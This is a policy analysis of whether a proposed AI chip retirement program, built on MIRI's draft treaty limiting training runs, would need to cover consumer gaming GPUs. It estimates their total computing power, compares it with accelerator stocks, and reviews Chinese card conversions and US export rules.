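# Whether consumer gaming GPUs must be included in an AI chip retirement program

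## The retirement program and the hardware in question

In an AI chip retirement program, owners surrender their AI accelerators, usually for payment, and officials destroy or disable the hardware in a way that outsiders can verify. An AI accelerator is a chip designed and sold mainly for training or running AI in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. Supporters want to stop, or at least delay, the training of AI systems that they think nobody can yet build safely. Whether the program would also have to include gaming cards, the graphics cards people buy for their own computers, depends on how well those cards could replace the retired accelerators.

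### What a retirement program is for

Training a leading AI model takes so much computation that developers run thousands of specialized chips in parallel. Unlike programs and research papers, which anyone can copy, these chips are expensive, use a lot of power, and can be made by very few companies. A government that keeps track of the chips therefore has a fair idea of who could train a leading model, and it can prevent that training by removing them, until more are manufactured.

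The most developed proposal related to a retirement program is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI that surpasses people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Inspectors would have to approve smaller runs above 10²². Compliance would be checked through hardware because, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (May 2026), software is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs.

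Each country would have 120 days to find its AI chip clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and move them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models.

The draft relies less on destruction. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage the parts without permission. Governments may also buy chips from their owners, including defective ones at a reduced price to keep them from being repaired and reused. Scher and colleagues chose to consolidate working chips because they see no other feasible option at present short of destroying them all, since current chips lack the security features inspectors would need to monitor them remotely. The online treaty notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer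 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, add that chips in known places are easier to destroy later if a country keeps breaking the rules.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that keeps its accelerators could leave the agreement and train a dangerous model before others had time to react. If the world had instead decommissioned its chips and the supply chain behind them, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still choose consolidation, because it preserves the use of existing models and because they expect strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, to be enough. A retirement program gives up that use in exchange for the longer delay.

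Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside supervision, whatever their share of the total. They are responding to an objection that applies to either approach, which is that hunting for existing chips seems wasteful when new ones will soon outnumber them. Their argument is also relevant to gaming cards, since a program that exempted them would leave all of them unsupervised.

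### What a graphics card does

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with many small calculating units that work in parallel. A computer's main processor has a few powerful cores suited to long sequences of varied instructions, while a GPU is suited to doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Games need this because a scene consists of many points in space. To turn the camera, the GPU multiplies the coordinates of every point by a matrix, a grid of numbers that encodes the rotation. With the usual 4-by-4 matrix, this takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions per point, and each point can be calculated independently of the others.

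A neural network uses the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of parameters, the values that training adjusts. If the list has 4,096 entries and the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, this step takes about 17 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. During training, the computer also works backward through the layers, using more matrix multiplications to find how each parameter should change. For a large language model, it repeats this process over trillions of fragments of text.

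Nvidia builds Tensor Cores into both its accelerators and its gaming cards. In a post for developers, it describes them as units that multiply small matrices and add up the results in a single instruction. Gaming cards have them because games now use neural networks too. Nvidia's white paper on its RTX Blackwell cards describes DLSS, a set of techniques in which a neural network generates most of the pixels on the screen with a fraction of the usual computation. The same Tensor Cores also speed up the training of AI models.

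### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Since chips differ in speed, Scher and colleagues measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s, often rounded to 990 trillion, which is an H100's theoretical maximum speed on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises twice that figure by assuming that the chip can skip half the entries in a matrix because they are zeros. The H100-equivalent excludes this speedup.

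No training run reaches its chips' theoretical rate, because chips wait for data from memory or for results from other chips. The share of that rate that a run achieves is its utilization. Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100s computing with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed. They assume 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. The chips then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful FLOP per second, reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. At 10 percent utilization, the same chips would need more than a month for the smaller run and ten years for the larger one. Estimating what a group of chips can train therefore requires knowing their utilization as well as their number.

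### How a gaming card differs from an accelerator

The table below compares the H100 with the GeForce RTX 5090, the most powerful gaming card of the RTX Blackwell generation. The H100's memory, link and power figures come from Nvidia. Those for the RTX 5090 come from a specification database entry, HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, and Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists the same memory. The H100's price is based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The RTX 5090's price is the launch price given in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*, and shops may well charge more.

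| | H100 (SXM version) | GeForce RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix rate | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 209.5 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 GB, HBM | 32 GB, GDDR7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s |
| Link to other chips | NVLink, 900 GB/s | PCIe slot |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 575 W |
| Form | Module for servers with 4 or 8 GPUs | Card for a desktop PC |
| Price | About $31,000 | $1,999 |

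The H100's lead in raw arithmetic speed is modest. Between four and five RTX 5090s match one H100, though together they draw about 2,700 watts, compared with its 700. The RTX 5090's speed doubles if it also keeps its running sums in 16-bit numbers, but training normally keeps them in 32-bit numbers for accuracy. According to MIRI, the H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That range probably overstates the capacity of ordinary PCs, since the H100 is already nearly 5 times as fast as the top gaming card, and any card less than half as fast as that one falls outside the range. The H100 is also no longer new, and *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that data center GPUs are improving in performance faster than consumer ones.

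Memory is a more serious handicap for the gaming card. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, and training requires additional memory for working data. Neither chip can hold that much, so developers split the model across several chips, and they need more chips when each has only 32 GB. Bandwidth also matters, because a chip sits idle when it can't fetch data fast enough. The accelerator's stacked memory, HBM, delivers data nearly twice as fast as the gaming card's cheaper GDDR.

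When developers split a model across chips, the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. H100s in one server use NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection, for this. The RTX 5090 has only PCIe, the general-purpose connection on a PC motherboard. The H100 has both, and its PCIe connection carries 128 GB/s, about a seventh of what its NVLink connection carries. Four or five gaming cards may therefore match an H100's rated computing performance but still train a large model more slowly.

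IAPS found that high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs and offer about three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. The ratio calculated from the table is a little over three. Nvidia has good reason to keep its business customers from buying consumer GPUs instead. It has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer GPUs, and its consumer driver license forbids use in data centers.

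The product lines still overlap. Nvidia sells a version of the H100 as an air-cooled PCIe card, and the chip design in the RTX 5090 is also used in the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 GB of memory, according to Chips and Cheese's technical analysis *Blackwell*. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and their definition could cover hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Anyone drafting a retirement program would have to decide how to classify cards like the RTX PRO 6000 before considering gaming cards.

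### The dispute over gaming cards

The argument for including gaming cards is that, although each is weak, enough of them might substitute for the accelerators that governments had just paid to destroy. Once the accelerators were gone, gaming cards would make up a larger share of the remaining computing power, and anyone determined to train a forbidden model would have to consider them.

Better algorithms strengthen this worry. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. They warn that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if nothing interrupted the trend. A retirement program would face this problem in full without restrictions on the research that drives the trend. Scher and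 colleagues propose such restrictions rather than monitoring home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

People who would exempt gaming cards doubt that the cards could substitute for AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese deal to track AI chips. It argues that delays and memory limits make each small chip far less useful than its nominal rate suggests, and that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist enough computers. The point about secrecy is a good reason to doubt that a covert project would work. It has less force when a state has openly left the agreement or volunteers recruit publicly, because noticing a training run does not stop it.

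Accelerators are mostly in data centers, where officials can find them and negotiate with a company. Gaming cards are in private homes, and most of their owners bought them to play games. A program that took these cards would burden a great many people who pose no threat, and officials would have to search homes for small devices. MIRI chose its thresholds to leave out most household and personal use.

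Gaming cards could be used in two quite different projects, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as a single threat. In a pooled run, the cards stay in their owners' homes and work together over the ordinary internet. The organizer doesn't have to buy hardware, but has to recruit a great many owners or hijack their machines, and is limited by slow home connections. Scher and colleagues regard 25 gigabits per second as faster than internet connections outside data centers, and even that is nearly 300 times slower than NVLink. In a racked cluster, one operator buys cards and installs them in a single building with a fast network. This avoids the slow home connections, but the operator has to pay for the cards and electricity, and investigators can look for the purchases and the building.

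Evidence about gaming cards in data centers does not carry over to cards pooled across homes, or the reverse. The delays the essay describes are a serious obstacle for cards in homes but a much smaller one for cards in a rack. IAPS studied Chinese buyers who might put gaming cards into data centers and judged the practical obstacles manageable with substantial engineering effort, but that finding doesn't show what the same cards could do over home internet connections. The remedies also differ. Collecting cards from households would take them out of a pooled run, while controls on bulk sales might stop a buyer from filling a warehouse but would not remove cards already in homes.

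## How much computing power gaming cards hold

Nobody keeps a register of the gaming cards in people's homes, so any estimate has to start from sales. Converting the cards to H100-equivalents then takes one formula:

H100-equivalents = sum over card models of (number of cards × 16-bit matrix rate) ÷ 990 trillion FLOP/s

A card's matrix rate, the speed at which its Tensor Cores multiply matrices, is known from Nvidia's specifications. The number of cards and the mix of models are much less certain.

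### How many cards are in use

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted 11.5 million graphics cards shipped for desktop PCs in the last quarter of 2025 (as relayed by the trade news site I-Connect007), 11.8 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Peddie 2026, *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*) and 12.5 million in the second (Peddie 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). At this pace manufacturers ship about 47 million cards a year. The firm's count for the second quarter of 2025 was 11.6 million, 22 percent more than a year earlier (Peddie 2025, *Q2’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter*), which implies about 38 million a year in 2024.

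These counts are slightly inconsistent. For example, an increase from 11.8 to 12.5 million is 6 percent, but the firm announced 10 percent. An error of a few percent is small, however, compared with the uncertainty about how long people keep their cards. Nvidia launched the GTX 1650 in 2019 and the RTX 3060 in 2021, and both were still among the five most common GPUs on the games platform Steam at the end of 2025. Five years is therefore a cautious estimate of service life. Multiplying annual sales by five gives between 190 and 235 million desktop cards in use, depending on which year's sales are used.

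Peddie's own forecast implies a similar number. He expects 193 million cards to be in use in 2030, after an average decline of 2.5 percent a year from 2025. If that decline refers to cards in use, which he doesn't make clear, his forecast implies that about 220 million were in use in 2025.

*NVIDIA Claws Away More PC GPU Market Share From Intel & AMD* (Mujtaba, 2025) reports a much higher forecast from the firm: almost 3 billion PC GPUs in use by 2028, with a "market penetration" of 23 percent for discrete graphics cards. Most of the 3 billion are integrated graphics, small GPUs built into a PC's main processor. Twenty-three percent of 3 billion would be about 690 million discrete GPUs, or more than 14 years of desktop shipments at the present rate. Laptops could account for part of the difference, but "penetration" may not mean a share of GPUs in use, so 690 million is at most a rough upper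 limit.

The estimate below uses 200 million desktop cards. A service life of four years would lower this to about 150 million, and seven years would raise it to about 300 million.

### Which cards they are

The best public evidence on the mix of models is the Steam Hardware Survey. Each month Valve, which runs Steam, asks a sample of users for permission to record their computers' hardware. In July 2026, 3.63 percent of the computers had an RTX 4060 and 3.62 percent had an RTX 5070, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* (2026). The older RTX 3060 still led the list in May. Wccftech's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 GPUs Appear On Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that the top five models made up 27 percent of the total in December 2025: the RTX 3060, the laptop and desktop versions of the RTX 4060, the RTX 3050 and the GTX 1650. None of these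 cards is fast by current standards.

The survey's results depend heavily on who is sampled. *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* (Khan, 2026) reported that the RTX 5070's share jumped from 2.87 to 9.42 percent between January and February 2026. Owners can't have bought that many cards in a month. TweakTown (2026) linked the jump partly to more computers in internet cafes, and noted that Nvidia's overall share rose to 84.7 percent at the same time. *GeForce RTX 3060 reclaims top spot and RDNA 4 finally appears* (TweakTown, 2026) reported that Nvidia's share was back at 72.8 percent a month later, with the RTX 3060 again in first place. Valve has also changed how it reports GPUs, which may be why AMD's newest cards suddenly climbed the list in May, according to *Radeon RX 9070 XT is now AMD's most popular PC gaming GPU* (TweakTown, 2026).

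The survey also covers a different population from the shipment figures. Valve includes laptops and integrated graphics, and it misses cards in drawers or in computers without Steam. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Discrete GPU Market Share Surges To 94%* reports that Nvidia had 94 percent of discrete GPU shipments in the second quarter of 2025, which is far above its share on Steam. We can use the survey to sort cards into rough classes, but its percentages can't be applied directly to the 200 million.

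### What one card is worth

A card's matrix rate is the number of its Tensor Cores, times the operations each performs per clock cycle, times the clock speed. The RTX 5090 has 680 Tensor Cores. Each performs 128 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers when it keeps its running sums in 32 bits, and the card runs at up to 2.407 billion cycles a second. The product is 209.5 trillion FLOP/s. Tensor Cores in the two previous generations of gaming cards also perform 128 such operations per cycle, so those cards' rates can be calculated from Nvidia's core counts and clock speeds.

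| Card | Tensor Cores | Boost clock (GHz) | Trillion FLOP/s, 32-bit sums | Trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit sums | H100-equivalents | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 (old midrange) | 112 | 1.78 | 25.5 | 51 | 0.026–0.051 | 170 W |
| RTX 4060 (recent midrange) | 96 | 2.46 | 30.2 | 60 | 0.031–0.061 | 115 W |
| RTX 5070 (current midrange) | 192 | 2.51 | 61.7 | 123 | 0.062–0.125 | 250 W |
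| RTX 4090 | 512 | 2.52 | 165.2 | 330 | 0.167–0.334 | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 | 680 | 2.41 | 209.5 | 419 | 0.212–0.423 | 575 W |

On the lower rating, it takes 39 RTX 3060s to match one H100, but only six RTX 4090s.

The higher rating is for adding in 16 bits, and the lower one is for adding in 32 bits. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products, often thousands. Once a 16-bit sum becomes large, it loses small contributions that matter in training. In the common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers above 2,048 are 2 apart, so adding 0.5 changes nothing. Unlike a gaming card, the H100 reaches its full rate with 32-bit sums, so the lower rating is the fairer comparison. The higher rating is still a useful upper bound, because a skilled programmer could recover some of the lost speed by keeping short partial sums in 16 bits and regularly adding them to a 32-bit total.

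Sparsity, the skipping of zeros that doubles Nvidia's advertised rates, can also distort comparisons. Nvidia applies the doubling to both gaming cards and accelerators, so it cancels out when both figures include it. Dividing a gaming card's rate with sparsity by the H100's rate without it gives a result twice as high as it should be. For the RTX 5090, that mistake gives 0.423, the same result as using the card's rate with 16-bit sums. Nvidia's advertised 3,352 "AI TOPS" for the card is even further from its training speed. That figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity and 16-bit sums, and is 16 times the lower rating.

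The factor of two between a card's higher and lower ratings can decide whether it counts at all. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects how much computing power AI developers will have, leaves out chips far below the H100 by setting a minimum Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 4,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so the minimum at 16 bits is 250 trillion FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 meet it only on the higher rating.

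### The total

The next table divides the 200 million desktop cards into classes and assigns every card in a class the computing rate of one typical model. Each class's share is an assumption guided by the Steam survey. The first class contains cards such as the GTX 1650, which have no Tensor Cores and add almost nothing to the total. The table groups AMD and Intel cards with Nvidia cards of similar speed, which overstates their usefulness for training because most training software is written for Nvidia hardware.

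| Class | Assumed share | Cards | H100-equivalents, 32-bit sums | H100-equivalents, 16-bit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Tensor Cores | 20% | 40 million | about 0 | about 0 |
| Like the RTX 3060 | 35% | 70 million | 1.8 million | 3.6 million |
| Like the RTX 4060 | 25% | 50 million | 1.5 million | 3.1 million |
| Like the RTX 5070 | 17% | 34 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| RTX 4090 | 2% | 4 million | 0.7 million | 1.3 million |
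| RTX 5090 | 1% | 2 million | 0.4 million | 0.8 million |
| Total | 100% | 200 million | 6.5 million | 13.1 million |

Desktop gaming cards therefore hold about 6.5 million H100-equivalents on the lower rating and 13 million on the higher. If the stock is anywhere from 150 to 300 million cards, the range widens to 5–20 million.

The result is less sensitive to the mix of cards than one might expect. If all 200 million cards were RTX 3060s, the lower total would still be 5.1 million. It would reach 42 million only if all of them were RTX 5090s.

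### Compared with AI accelerators

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the stock of accelerators from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, but that figure is already out of date. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 12 million had been sold by the middle of 2025, 16 million by the end of September and 20 million by the end of the year. Not all of these chips were running, because data centers need weeks or months to install them.

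Two ways of updating the figure to mid-2026 both give about 31 million H100-equivalents. The first uses growth in the whole stock. Li calculated for Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the combined 8-bit rate of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million. The second uses new sales. Epoch AI's Josh You found, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents. At that growth rate, the next two quarters add 5 million and 6.3 million, which also brings the total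 to about 31 million. Another quarter at the same pace would bring the stock to 39 million by the end of September 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit rates, while this report uses 16-bit rates. The difference hardly matters for this comparison, because going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the rate of both an H100 and a recent gaming card. *AI Chip Sales* calls such paper specifications an imperfect proxy for real performance. The database covers only dedicated accelerators, so it doesn't already include gaming cards.

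The desktop gaming cards are equal to between a fifth and two fifths of 31 million H100-equivalents, and would have been equal to between two fifths and four fifths of the December 2025 figure. The gaming stock barely changed between the two dates. A year's shipments of 47 million cards add between 1.4 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents on the lower rating, depending on whether the typical new card is closer to an RTX 4060 or an RTX 5070, but owners also discard old cards. Google's stock of AI chips alone grows faster. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

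An accelerator also holds far more computing power than a gaming card. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators by late 2025. The average accelerator therefore had about as much computing power as one H100. The average gaming card in the table has about a thirtieth of that, or a fifteenth on the higher rating. A retirement program would have to collect between 15 and 30 gaming cards to remove as much computing power as one accelerator holds.

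Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute amount of computing power left unsupervised. If they are right, the shrinking ratio matters less than the total of 6.5 million H100-equivalents. That is almost four times the roughly 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and services. If governments stopped the production of accelerators but left gaming cards on sale, the unsupervised stock would also keep growing.

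### How much sits in the top cards

Collecting only the most powerful cards would be much easier than collecting them all. In the table, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 make up 3 percent of the cards and hold 17 percent of the computing power. Collecting all 6 million would lower the total from 6.5 to 5.4 million H100-equivalents. To remove half of the computing power, officials would also have to collect the RTX 5070 class, for a total of 40 million cards.

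The assumption that the two top models make up 3 percent of cards is probably too high. In January 2026 the RTX 5080, which is cheaper than either of them, was just outside the 20 most common GPUs on Steam, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 joins the RTX 3060*. The two models hold about 9 percent of the computing power if they make up only 1.5 percent of cards, and 30 percent if they make up 6 percent. Their share may be rising, since Peddie noticed a surge in sales of high-end cards in 2026 and suspects that buyers were rushing to buy before prices rose.

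Collecting only some of the cards therefore removes little of the total computing power, but it does more to limit a project that can only use powerful cards. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB, while the standard RTX 3060 and the RTX 5070 have 12 GB and the RTX 4060 has 8 GB. If a training run needed at least 24 GB in every node, it could not use most of the 200 million cards, and most of the rest would be RTX 4090s, RTX 5090s and older high-end cards such as the RTX 3090.

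### Laptops, consoles and Apple computers

Peddie's count of desktop cards leaves out gaming laptops, which are clearly numerous, since the laptop RTX 4060 was among the top five on Steam. A laptop GPU usually has the same design as a desktop card but runs more slowly to save power and limit heat. If there are 100 million gaming laptops, which is a guess, and each is worth about 0.025 H100-equivalents on the lower rating, they add 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 5 million on the higher rating. That would raise the total by almost 40 percent, to between 9 and 18 million. Overall GPU shipments can't be used to check the guess, because the 75.5 million PC GPUs that TechSpot (2026) reported for the second quarter of 2026 include integrated graphics.

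Game consoles also contain capable GPUs. Sony rates the PlayStation 5 at 10.3 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, and it can process 16-bit numbers about twice as fast. A hundred million such consoles would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents. But their owners can't normally use them for training, since a console only runs software that its manufacturer has approved. Sony or Microsoft could in principle use millions of consoles for training by sending out a software update. Since a government can supervise those two companies, a program would gain little by collecting the consoles.

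In Apple's computers, the GPU is part of the main chip and shares its memory, so an expensive Mac can hold a larger model than any gaming card. But Macs do arithmetic more slowly. An ordinary recent Mac reaches about 4 trillion FLOP/s, so even 100 million of them would add less than half a million H100-equivalents. Apple has begun to build matrix units into its GPUs, so newer Macs will each add more.

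### A total on paper

These figures assume that every card works at its rated speed, all the time, on the same task, which will never happen. Running the desktop cards in the table at full power would take about 29 gigawatts, not counting the rest of each computer. H100s with the same rated computing power would need less than 5 gigawatts. Household owners would have to pay for the electricity their cards used, and they couldn't play games on them in the meantime.

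Rated speed also leaves out memory and connections between GPUs. IAPS estimated that data center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035. That estimate was for high-end consumer cards in data centers, so a training run that pooled cards in people's homes would lose more speed to slow internet connections.

In Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, people lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI. The desktop gaming cards in the table have a rated total of 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 2,700 times as much. The comparison is rough, because protein simulation uses more precise and therefore slower arithmetic, and the volunteers' cards were older. Even if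 those differences account for a factor of ten, Folding@home's peak was equivalent to less than half a percent of the gaming cards' rated total.

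## Gaming cards gathered into data centers

The models an operator can train on a cluster of racked gaming cards depend mainly on how many cards are for sale and how well they work in a server.

### A forecast of Chinese stockpiling

IAPS examined this for China, where developers might collect gaming cards because US export controls restrict sales of the best accelerators. Its results are forecasts, made before 2025 and extending to 2035. IAPS simulated how many high-end cards a Chinese "stockpiler" could acquire, and used published research and interviews with distributed computing specialists to estimate how much training speed would be lost.

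The simulations cover three scenarios. In the baseline, the stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking stricter controls. IAPS thought this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking largely worked and policy on gaming cards didn't change much. In the massive investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because the US government would probably react, and used it as an upper bound. In the improved enforcement scenario, the stockpiler can import fewer cards legally and has to smuggle others.

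IAPS concluded that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the computing power IAPS expected OpenAI to use for the then unreleased GPT-5. It would not keep China level with the leading developers, and would probably have at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

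Gaming cards offered training at a lower hardware cost, even if, as IAPS estimated, data center GPUs would train large models three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. At a tenth of the price and a third of the speed, gaming cards do the same training for less than a third of the hardware cost. At a fifth of the speed, they would cost half as much as data center GPUs.

The IAPS estimate of three times seems to overstate the performance of gaming cards. With 32-bit sums, the H100 is almost five times as fast as the RTX 5090 and six times as fast as the RTX 4090. The ratio falls to three only with the RTX 4090's higher rating. By 2025 Nvidia was also selling accelerators faster than the H100. A stockpiler might therefore need twice as many cards as the estimate implies.

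Even so, the study is less reassuring for a retirement program than for export policy. IAPS asked whether gaming cards could keep China close to a moving frontier, whereas a retirement program is meant to stop training runs above a fixed size. A hundred thousand RTX 4090s, fewer than IAPS thought a buyer could get, can together perform 1.65 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with 32-bit accumulation. Even at 10 percent utilization, they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about a week.

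### From gaming PC to server

Chinese workshops have since shown how to deal with some of the practical obstacles that IAPS considered manageable.

Gaming cards have less memory than data center chips such as the H100, so training a large model takes more of them. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (which shows how to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that steady the changes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 GB, enough to fill 14 H100s, 35 RTX 5090s or 47 RTX 4090s. Intermediate results take additional memory.

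Workshops have responded by adding memory. The RTX 4090's normal circuit board has room for 12 memory chips of 2 GB each. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes a card rebuilt with 48 GB, on a board much like the older RTX 3090's, with room for 12 chips on each side. With 48 GB per card, the same model fits on 24 cards instead of 47. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* reports RTX 5090s rebuilt with 80 or 128 GB, at least as much as an H100. The extra memory doesn't make the cards calculate any faster.

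Workshops can't add NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, NVLink is more than ten times as fast as PCIe 4.0, the connection on an RTX 4090. The RTX 5090's newer PCIe connection is twice as fast as the 4090's but still far slower than NVLink.

How much this matters depends on how the developer divides the model. One method splits every matrix among the cards, which must then combine their partial results in each layer. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia's documentation recommends using this method only on chips joined by NVLink. Another method gives each card a few complete layers, so it passes only its final results to the next card.

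Cards must exchange far more data when a developer splits a model's matrices among them than when each card holds complete layers. As a rough example, suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per fragment of text, and the developer divides it among 40 cards that each achieve 100 trillion FLOP/s. One forward pass over 4,096 fragments takes each card about 0.14 seconds of arithmetic. If each card holds two complete layers, it sends 67 MB to the next card, which takes about 0.001 seconds at 64 GB/s, the speed of an RTX 5090's slot in each direction. If the developer splits the matrices instead, the cards must combine 67 MB of results twice in every layer. Each combination moves the data about twice, so each card sends some 21 GB, which takes 0.33 seconds, more than twice as long as the arithmetic.

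When a model is divided by layers, cards late in the sequence have to wait for the first results. Developers shorten the wait by sending many small batches through one after another. The lack of NVLink therefore limits the choice of methods and lowers utilization, but it doesn't prevent training.

Size and cooling are easier to fix. An RTX 4090 can take up four slots in a computer, according to Windows Central's *Chinese GPU recycling factories have a workaround*, while a version with a blower takes up two. A blower is a fan that pushes air along the card and out of the case, so cards can sit close together. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes workers at a factory moving the GPU and memory chips from gaming cards to compact boards with blowers. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in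 China* describes production lines that do the same with RTX 5090s. The conversion doesn't reduce the cards' high power consumption.

The last obstacle is Nvidia's software license. Under the February 2025 version, the driver software that GeForce gaming cards need "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The restriction dates from December 2017 (Farhan, 2017, *Nvidia Revokes GeForce Driver License For Use In Data Centres*). In another version of the license, Nvidia made an exception for blockchain processing, the work that cryptocurrency miners do. A customer who breaks the terms loses the license and must destroy the software. That penalty can deter a company that depends on Nvidia's support, but a government that has left a treaty, or a company hiding its data center, has little reason to care about it.

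### The trade in rebuilt cards

Some of these cards ended up in commercial data centers. OC3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D* reports that Chinese companies used RTX 4090D and RTX 4080 Super cards, modified to have twice the memory, in AI cloud servers. The RTX 4090D is a slightly slower RTX 4090 made for China.

Demand for the cards was weak. In *China's AI data centers resort to reselling graphics cards*, Liang and Chen of the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported that operators were selling theirs. According to Tech-Critter's account of the report, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB dumped by Chinese data centers*, data centers needed to use more than 70 percent of their capacity to make a profit but were using less than 20 percent. Some owners refurbished and sold their 48 GB cards because recovering the cost by renting them out would have taken years.

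Most of the evidence for this trade comes from videos, a forum post and the technology press. It shows that workshops can convert gaming cards using industrial methods, but gives little indication of how many they have converted. The reports also do not describe anyone training a very large model on the cards. At the time of its study, IAPS thought that Chinese users were probably running only small or moderate AI workloads on gaming cards.

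### Export rules on both sides

The US government began restricting exports of accelerators to China in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the rules, and Nvidia lists the RTX 4090 among the products that have needed a license since then. Buyers rushed to get the card before the restriction took effect. In the United States, the card had been easy to find at $1,599, but its price rose to more than $2,200, according to PC Gamer's *RTX 4090s reportedly being stockpiled as China ban looms*.

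The rules contain an exception for powerful gaming cards, since they are not designed or marketed for data centers. An exporter can notify the Bureau of Industry and Security instead of applying for a full license, according to the Bureau's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. But the Bureau's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* states that each notification can name only one end user and no distributor. The exception is therefore easier to use for a bulk sale to one company than for sales to gamers through shops. The Bureau does at least learn who the bulk buyer is, and it can refuse.

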